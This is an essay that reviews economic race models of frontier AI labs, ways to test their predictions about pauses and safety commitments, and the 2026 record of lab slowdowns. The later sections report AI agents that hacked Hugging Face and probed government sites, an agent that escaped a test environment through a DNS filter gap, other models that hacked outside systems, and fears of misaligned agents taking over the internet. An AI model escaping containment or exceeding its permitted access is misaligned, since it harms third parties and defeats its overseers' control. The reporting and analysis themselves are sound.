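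Labs speed up because safety research and delay are partly substitutes. Extra safety research removes some of the hazard that another month of delay would have removed, so waiting becomes less valuable, while a head start improves a lab's odds as much as before. More productive safety research also makes labs speed up. If each month of research yielded 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but labs would race faster, which would cancel about a quarter of the gain and leave the chance at 66 percent.

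The model probably exaggerates this response. In the model, serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff, so labs can take computing power away from customers without lowering that payoff. In the case where labs put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, they serve no customers. A real company would lose its revenue long before that, which would limit how far it could speed up.

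A safety requirement can also be combined with a limit on the speed of AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests requiring companies to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every lab's capability research to 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, even without extra safety spending.

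### Publishing every finding

In the model, full openness slows labs as much as a common rule does. Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same knowledge. If one lab does enough extra research to bring progress forward by a month, every lab arrives a month sooner. No lab's odds of winning the prize change, so the lab that did the research gains only the 0.25 percent from earlier profits. The hazard rises by the full V, because every lab's systems have advanced. The lab therefore weighs V against r, the same comparison that underlies the common rule.

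In this model, labs that learned more from each other would cut their own research until they were back at the same pace, so the common worry that sharing discoveries would speed everyone up doesn't hold. AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning in proposing that companies publish the results of their required safety research. A company that secretly used the computing power for that research to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

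Actual openness falls well short of Gan's assumption. The best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At the baseline κ, a four-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 40 percent, so a delay of that length would restore some of the competition. Releasing a finished model also doesn't reveal everything its developer learned while making it.

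Gan assumes that labs publish their findings but doesn't explain why they would. A lab that kept its findings secret while reading everyone else's would gain a lead, so keeping labs open would itself require a rule that binds every lab. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings, and it includes the danger of losing control over AI but not deliberate misuse by people who obtain it.

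### A prediction about the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that it is voluntary. Gan predicts that it will not slow development, because each lab still gains as much from a head start as before. Making the Accord legally binding wouldn't change this, since each lab would still be free to choose its speed.

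The early evidence is consistent with the prediction. On November 11, six weeks after the signing, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which Epoch AI had estimated at 14 points a year. But Anthropic had presumably done much of the work on that model before it signed, and the index measures released models, not the share of computing power that goes into research.

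Even a longer record without a slowdown would barely test Gan's model, because almost any theory predicts that an agreement that doesn't limit the speed of development won't slow it. The model's prediction about safety spending is more distinctive. If the audits make AI development safer, labs should put a larger share of their computing power into capability research. If development became safer and that share stayed the same or fell, with no other change to explain it, that would be evidence against the model.

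### What the numbers rest on

Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the three companies from AI Futures Project. The group had offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan's model shows how a contest and a shared danger can combine to produce a race, but does not estimate the size of the effect in the real industry.

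Gan bases the value of safety research on another of the group's examples, in which government limits on risk cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates how much a month of safety research must achieve to produce it. But the group was describing a different policy, continuing regulation based on outside risk assessments.

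Gan also infers the strength of the contest from an assumed level of racing. The model assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, at which point V is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percent, and Gan sets κ so that the contest accounts for the rest. The calculation uses no data on customers or markets. The finding that the contest is the main cause of racing therefore follows largely from the assumed speed and danger.

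A lower risk of catastrophe changes the results considerably. Gan recalculates the model with a 25 percent risk, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

| | 75% danger | 25% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
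| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Share of the risk gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| The same share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower danger level of 25 percent, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. The paper's formulas imply that the rule would raise each lab's expected payoff by only about 19 percent, whereas in the baseline the payoff more than triples. Labs that believed the danger was this low would therefore have much less reason to ask for a common rule.

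The recalculation also shows that the fitted contest has little to do with any actual market. At 25 percent danger, the hurdle implies that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, down from 2.5, even though customers and products are unchanged.

The calibration fails when the assumed danger is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality would then push labs past 50 percent research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, below that limit, but those estimates are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, where the chance of catastrophe should be higher.

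The assumed 50 percent research share is easier to check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and that most of Anthropic's spending on computing that year went to research and training (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The assumption is therefore reasonable for the period before takeoff. But in the model, only fear of catastrophe keeps labs from putting 95 percent into research, while real companies also serve customers because customers pay them. An even split doesn't show that companies fear catastrophe as much as Gan's labs do.

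Another difficulty is that the model's predictions depend heavily on the number of labs. With the baseline κ, the hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Research's predicted share rises from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three and the maximum of 95 percent with four. Epoch AI counts five leading developers, and the model predicts 95 percent for five as well, about twice OpenAI's actual share. Gan can bring the prediction back to 50 percent by refitting κ, in which case the contest accounts for 83 percent of the gap if it is removed first.

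Gan's model, like that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the view that having more labs is more dangerous. However, the result that each lab races harder when there are more labs assumes that they divide a fixed amount of danger among themselves. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in Gan's examples with one to five labs.

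The calibration also fails if takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous and waiting is worth less. AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so some are too short for any κ to produce a 50 percent research share. If κ keeps its baseline value, labs facing a 9-month takeoff put 95 percent of their computing power into research and finish in 7 months.

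## How to test the predictions about pauses and commitments

Race models are easiest to test where their predictions conflict. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* implies that a race with more labs is more dangerous, while Polborn's model usually implies that adding developers beyond the first two makes a race less dangerous. The table below sorts the main predictions by whether a change leads developers to less or more restraint. Restraint can mean going slower or taking more precautions, because many of the models include only one of these. "On stopping" refers to *Racing to Ruin* and "on pacing" to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

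| Change | Less restraint | More restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller lead | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if capabilities are public | Fudenberg and Koh on pacing, for the leader; Stafford and colleagues, if rivals are very hostile |
| More developers | Armstrong and colleagues, usually; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Han and colleagues; Gan, if labs divide a fixed danger | Polborn, beyond two or three developers |
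| Nearer prize | Han and colleagues; Gan, if takeoff is shorter | None |
| Higher danger | Tan, if a developer thinks it is safer than its rival; Fudenberg and Koh on stopping, if the danger outlasts development | Fudenberg and Koh on stopping, if a stop ends the danger; Fudenberg and Koh on pacing; Roussel and colleagues; Han and colleagues; Gan |
| Better information about rivals | Armstrong and colleagues, usually; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if small advantages are decisive; Fudenberg and Koh on stopping, at intermediate trust | Fudenberg and Koh on pacing; Fudenberg and Koh on stopping, at higher trust; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if luck matters more |

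Only the row on a nearer prize has no disagreement, partly because few of the models include a prize whose distance can change.

The row on leads may be the most useful, since outsiders can estimate leads from public benchmarks. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose lead shrinks cuts its precautions to stay in front. In the pacing model, a leader that slows down gives up its lead, because the follower keeps racing until it catches up, but the leader loses little if its lead is small. In the earlier pacing example, with a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, the formulas of Fudenberg and Koh imply that a leader at the limit of what safety research can handle will slow down if its lead is less than about a year and a half of full-speed work, and keep racing if its lead is larger. If a lead shrank from two years to one, the Armstrong model would therefore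 predict weaker precautions, while the pacing model would predict a slowdown. The pacing prediction holds only if the leader expects the follower to slow down too after catching up.

### Rising capability pulls both ways

As AI grows more capable, the prize gets closer, which favors racing in the repeated race of Han and colleagues. The danger also tends to rise, which favors restraint in most of the models. So the popular forecast that safety promises will weaken as capability grows doesn't follow from race models in general.

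The payoffs in the repeated race show that a closer prize and a higher setback risk can offset each other. Safe play spreads when the risk is above about 64 percent if the prize is a million steps away, but only above about 78 percent if it is 100 steps away. At a risk of 70 percent, developers would therefore play safe with the prize far away and unsafe with it close. But if the risk had risen to 80 percent by the time the prize was close, they would still play safe. This is only a rough guide to a single race, because the model compares separate races.

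In the pacing model, firms that are level with each other pause when capability is slightly ahead of safety research but race when it is far ahead. As capability rises, restraint could therefore increase for a while and then collapse. To test this, researchers would need to measure progress in both capability and safety, but there is no agreed scale for safety.

The two effects may also arrive together. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month takeoff, when the prize is closest. If a promise weakened during those months, the timing alone wouldn't show why. Events that change one belief much more than the other would help. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive two years sooner mainly brings the prize closer, while an accident mainly makes the technology look more dangerous. Developers' private forecasts of both the prize's arrival and the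 danger would be better still, but developers would have to record them at regular intervals.

### What rivals do after one developer stops

According to the race account of pauses, a developer keeps going because it expects to lose ground if it stops. The models differ on what its rivals would do if it did stop. In Tan's model they keep going, while in *Racing to Ruin* a rational rival that learns the developer has stopped also stops if the danger is high enough.

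In Gan's model, if all the labs are level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's basic value, where N is the number of labs. That multiple is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. If the prize were worth five times the basic value, rivals would slow down in an industry of three labs, but in an industry of five they would speed up unless they were already at full speed.

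The race account would gain support if developers paused for longer when they could verify that their rivals had stopped, and resumed early when their rivals kept going. It would lose support if a developer kept up a long pause that set it back while a close rival advanced, without a law or outside pressure to explain it. If a developer kept racing after verifying that every close rival had stopped, that would be evidence against modeling the race as a coordination problem, but not against modeling it as a prisoner's dilemma.

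Researchers would need to know how much computing power each developer used for training and research each week, when it learned that a rival had paused, and how far ahead or behind it was. Release dates are a poor substitute for this data, because a company can pause training and keep releasing models it has already trained.

Developers also choose when to pause, and they will tend to do so when they expect rivals to follow or have little to lose by stopping. The pauses researchers can study may therefore make rivals look more cooperative than they usually are. An involuntary stop, such as one caused by a data center fire or a late chip delivery, avoids this problem. If rivals sped up while one developer was stopped, they probably saw a chance to get ahead. But they would know that the stop had nothing to do with caution, so their reaction wouldn't show whether a voluntary pause could persuade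 them to pause too.

### Whether weakening follows a rival's release

The race account predicts that when a rival gets close, a developer will weaken the safeguards it has committed to. This prediction would gain support if developers often loosened safeguards soon after a rival released a comparable model, and if the safeguards they loosened were mainly ones that delay a release. Evidence that they loosened them just as often when their lead was large or growing would weaken it. If developers instead tightened their safeguards as rivals caught up, that would count against the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but not against every race model, since in the pacing model a smaller lead makes the leader more willing to slow down.

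When rivals release models often, a policy change can closely follow a release by chance. Suppose a developer has four rivals that each release a major model every four months, on unrelated schedules. A policy change on a random date then has a 68 percent chance of falling within a month after some rival's release. If the developer weakened its policy five times on random dates, there is about a 15 percent chance that all five changes would fall within a month after a release. Researchers should therefore check whether changes that weaken a policy follow releases more often than changes that strengthen it.

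Researchers would need every dated version of each developer's policy, and reviewers to classify each change as weaker, stronger or neutral without knowing when it happened. They would also need internal records, because a company may have drafted a change long before the rival release that seems to have prompted it. Finally, they would need to track developers' practices as well as their written policies. A developer that cuts its testing before each release from eight weeks to two has weakened its safeguards even if its policy never set a minimum.

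Some policies may include a rival clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard if a competitor doesn't follow similar rules. Invoking the clause would be more direct evidence than timing, because the developer would be giving competition as its reason. That reason could still be an excuse for something the developer wanted to do anyway.

### Other explanations for the same events

Pauses and weakened promises can have causes that have little to do with rivals. The table lists evidence that would favor each of five such explanations over the race account.

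| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Developers learned that a risk was smaller | New test results came first, and developers relaxed only the safeguards against that risk, whether or not a rival was close |
| An incident alarmed everyone | Developers slowed soon after it without waiting for each other, including those with no close rival |
| Restraint is a bid for favorable regulation | The company backs rules that burden smaller competitors and opposes rules that would slow it down |
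| Computing power ran short | The slowdown began with a delivery delay or power shortage and ended when new capacity arrived |
| Political pressure changed | Developers in one country changed course together after a threat or an election, and foreign ones didn't |

The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 show how hard it can be to separate these. Within a day of Amodei's essay on pacing, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Martin mainly gives reasons for alarm. OpenAI had lost control of AI agents, which then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic had reported that people were trying to use its models for research that could help build bioweapons. Scientists and the public had also been growing more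 concerned for some time.

Alarm is compatible with a race, because Fudenberg and Koh also predict more restraint when developers see more danger. The explanations differ on whether a developer's restraint depends on its rivals. A developer motivated only by alarm would slow down whatever its rivals did. According to Martin, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin describes this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but if assurance would be enough to make them slow down, it is a coordination problem instead.

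It is also hard to tell whether a company calling for regulation wants to escape the race or wants rules that favor it. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Either kind of company could call for regulation while continuing at full speed, so the specific rules it supports are better evidence of its motive. A company trapped in the race should accept a limit that slows it and its rivals equally, while one seeking protection should prefer licenses or paperwork that it can afford and newcomers can't.

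Investors may also push a company to keep going when it has no close rival. Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, even a firm whose rival never got started would go more than half as far as two equal rivals could. So continued development by itself is not evidence of a race. A good test would compare developers that have close rivals with similar developers that don't.

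### Competition and quality in structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, made such a comparison among scientists to find out whether competition to publish first leads to worse research. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes standard measures of each structure's quality, such as the level of detail in the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on a paper's popularity.

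They theorized that important proteins attract more teams, which then rush for fear of losing the race. They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how many citations it would bring, using facts scientists could know in advance, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The study covered 20,434 structures, 16,215 of them from ordinary university and company labs.

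Within the ordinary labs, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Teams raced each other on about 6 percent of the less important proteins, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Researchers finished their work on the more important proteins about two and a half months sooner, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

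Important proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for a protein's size and complexity reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth, but those measures don't capture every difficulty. So Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about publishing first. These groups published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for ordinary labs. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall as steeply with importance in both kinds of lab.

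Quality fell more steeply in ordinary labs than in the structural-genomics groups. After subtracting the pattern in the structural-genomics groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition sped up work on the important proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The subtraction assumes that hidden difficulties affect both kinds of lab equally. If the structural-genomics groups also felt some pressure to be first, the 0.4 estimate is too low.

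Among ordinary labs, structures that turned out to be in a race had almost the same quality as the rest, which fits Hill and Stein's case less well. They argue that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, whether or not one turns up, and that actual races are a poor measure of that threat. This is plausible, but it makes their case depend on indirect comparisons. They also ran a survey experiment that randomly assigned scientists to imagine different levels of competition. Those told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

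An AI version of the study could treat each major model release as a project. For each one, researchers would need a forecast of the model's commercial value made before training, an estimate of how close rivals were to releasing something similar, and results from the same set of safety tests. An independent evaluator would have to run those tests before the developer fixed any problems that users found.

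The hardest part would be finding a comparison group of developers that build equally capable models but gain little from being first. There may not be any. Researchers could instead compare projects within one company, such as its main chatbot and a specialized model with no close competitor. Hill and Stein did something similar by comparing proteins studied by the same lead scientist. Work on the more important proteins was still of lower quality, but the gap in quality was about a quarter smaller and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

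Measuring the prize for finishing first would also help. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race to publish received 21 percent fewer citations. A similar estimate of how much revenue an AI developer loses by releasing second could replace some of the invented numbers in race models.

In structural biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers might not be able to redo their work after a catastrophe.

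### Competing emissions testers

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied whether competition leads businesses to break safety rules. It analyzed 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so facilities can't attract customers by charging less, and many customers want a pass. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return to the same facility the next year.

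Bennett and colleagues counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each facility. Each extra competitor was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after adjusting for neighborhood, mileage and the car's age and model. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so the lower figure means each extra competitor led to a pass for about one in 100 cars that should have failed.

An effect this small could have many causes, but it appeared where cheating was easiest or most rewarding.

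| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Established facilities | +0.07 points |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars | About zero |

The difference between older and newer cars is the most informative. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two incomplete self-checks but allow newer cars only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. New facilities had few regular customers and couldn't attract any by cutting prices. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch facilities, so testers had less reason to please them.

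The comparison group was 442 facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police departments and utilities. They had no customers to lose, and they weren't more lenient when other facilities were nearby. The paper's estimates imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each additional facility nearby. Competition can't explain a fall, so these facilities probably differed in other ways between areas with many facilities and areas with few, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

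Outside evaluators of AI models may be a close parallel to emissions testers. Gan says the White House Accord asks each company to have an independent external auditor or evaluator. If companies choose and pay these evaluators, the evaluators may compete by being lenient. A second evaluator that the company didn't choose could test this by examining a random sample of the same models. The results would match the pattern among emissions testers if the chosen evaluators reported fewer serious problems and the gap was larger where more evaluators competed for work. Government evaluators whose funding didn't depend on the company could serve as the comparison group.

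The difference between older and newer cars suggests another test, this one of the developers. Outsiders can easily check some safeguards, such as publishing a safety report, but are less likely to notice when a company weakens others, such as the time staff spend looking for dangerous behavior. If competition leads developers to weaken safeguards, a rival's release should affect the less visible ones more.

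### Few developers, secret training and flexible models

Hill and Stein studied thousands of projects, while AI has about five leading developers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a study would need about 100 releases with close rivals and 100 without. It would need even more because releases from the same company surely resemble each other. With a few dozen releases, a study could detect only a very large effect, and a null result would be weak evidence against smaller ones.

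Secrecy makes the dates of pauses unreliable. If a company releases models six months after training them, a pause in training in March will appear as a gap in releases in September, and researchers might look for the rivals' response six months too late. An embedded evaluator of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh suggest could record how much computing power the company used for training each week and publish the figures once they were no longer commercially sensitive.

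Flexible models are hard to test even with good data. Gan fits κ, the strength of the contest for the prize, to an assumed level of racing. The fitted κ is 0.061 if labs put 25 percent of their computing power into research and 0.082 if they put in 75 percent. Removing the contest first closes 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule in one case and 92 percent in the other. Very different observations would therefore lead to almost the same conclusion about what causes the race.

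A single observed research share also can't separate κ from π, the prize's share of what a lab expects to earn. A κ of 0.075 with a π of 0.5 predicts the same racing speed as a κ of 0.15 with a π of 0.25. Labs might be racing because a short lead matters a great deal, or because the prize is large. An estimate of what a developer loses by coming second would help distinguish these two explanations.

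Researchers can remove some of this flexibility by fixing a model's numbers before the event they want to explain. With κ held at 0.075, Gan's model predicts that if one of three labs left, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 11 percent. If they stayed at 50 percent, the original prediction would have failed, even though someone could still refit κ to match.

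Even with the numbers fixed, Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model allows both racing and pacing at middling levels of danger, because both are equilibria. A forecaster would have to say in advance which equilibrium the developers are in and what would move them out of it. For example, the forecaster might predict that developers now pacing would start racing if the delay before rivals could see each other's new capabilities grew from one year to four. In the earlier example, the longest delay that allows pacing at a hazard of 8 percent is 3.1 years, so continued pacing with a four-year delay would count against the model.

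## The record on pauses and slowdowns

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extinction risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the race between labs, since none could be confident that the others would pause too.

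Amodei (2026) gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because labs would have had no good use for the time. In his view, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei runs a company that ignored the letter, so he has a motive to say this. But if he is right, the labs would have refused even without rivals, and the letter's failure is weaker evidence for race models than people usually assume.

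By July 2026, many people inside the companies wanted at least the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then exceed anyone's ability to control it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask their employers to pause. Their reason was that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

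Shortly before that, the Anthropic Institute had published a more specific statement, which Felstead quotes. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That fits a coordination problem better than a prisoner's dilemma, but it is only a company's prediction about its own conduct.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause began with a model called Astra. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards each level of danger requires. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would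 slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on the tasks it attempts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

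OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it paused. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune pointed out that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the critical level. OpenAI may therefore have paused because of the incident, because of its earlier commitment, or both.

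Rivals had little opportunity to join because the pause was apparently over when OpenAI announced it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold and was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

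The second pause came after an OpenAI agent escaped a closed test environment on September 20. While searching for information, the agent found a gap in the filters on DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than its earlier incidents, but it abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more alignment work.

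OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running, so the pause delayed research but did not interrupt existing sales.

Condon reported that OpenAI decided to halt training on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause on September 20. OpenAI had said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it restarted after tightening security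 and cutting off internet access during frontier training.

OpenAI announced the pause five days after it began, on September 25, and the restart 22 days after it happened, on October 23. A rival relying on these announcements had six days to join the pause. If it had then waited for OpenAI to announce the restart, it would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. *Racing to Ruin* leaves out this danger because the firms in its model can't restart.

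Other companies had similar problems. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system during testing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. 北京商报 adds, without giving a source, that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. If this is accurate, two leading companies cut back their training within a few months of each other, each after problems in its own tests.

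### Amodei's September essay

*OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on September 9 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought labs might need to slow down as AI did more of the research and became harder to monitor. Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over the whole internet.

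He also urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This was a change from August, when Anthropic had treated the need for a pause as OpenAI's problem.

Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development, which he stressed did not mean halting training. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outside evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they can verify whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. The steps that would limit speed depended on other companies and on governments.

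*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Ninety minutes later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." That evening Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it.

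None of the three replies specified how much slower to go or when to start. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". OpenAI stopped training eight days after Altman's reply because of the agent's escape, not the essay.

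By October, OpenAI was calling both for the labs to act jointly and for governments to change the labs' incentives and help monitor them. It promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to publish specific proposals for pacing soon.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had taken some steps by itself. The most concrete was a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect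 the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment.

Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he said Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it was moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The January date in Constantin's headline refers to the planned start of the model's pretraining, not its release.

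Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the delay's effect. Modeling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, suggests that it will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

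Both men could be right because they are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a large share of Anthropic's lead over a competitor in starting its next model. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the model they begin in January can use what they learn. Lifland estimates that only about 5 to 7 percent of the delay carries through to the date that matters for safety.

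A less publicized measure may have a larger effect. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

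Amodei suggests that legislation impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every company, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying alone. Race models predict this kind of gap between what a company does alone and what it would accept under a common rule. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

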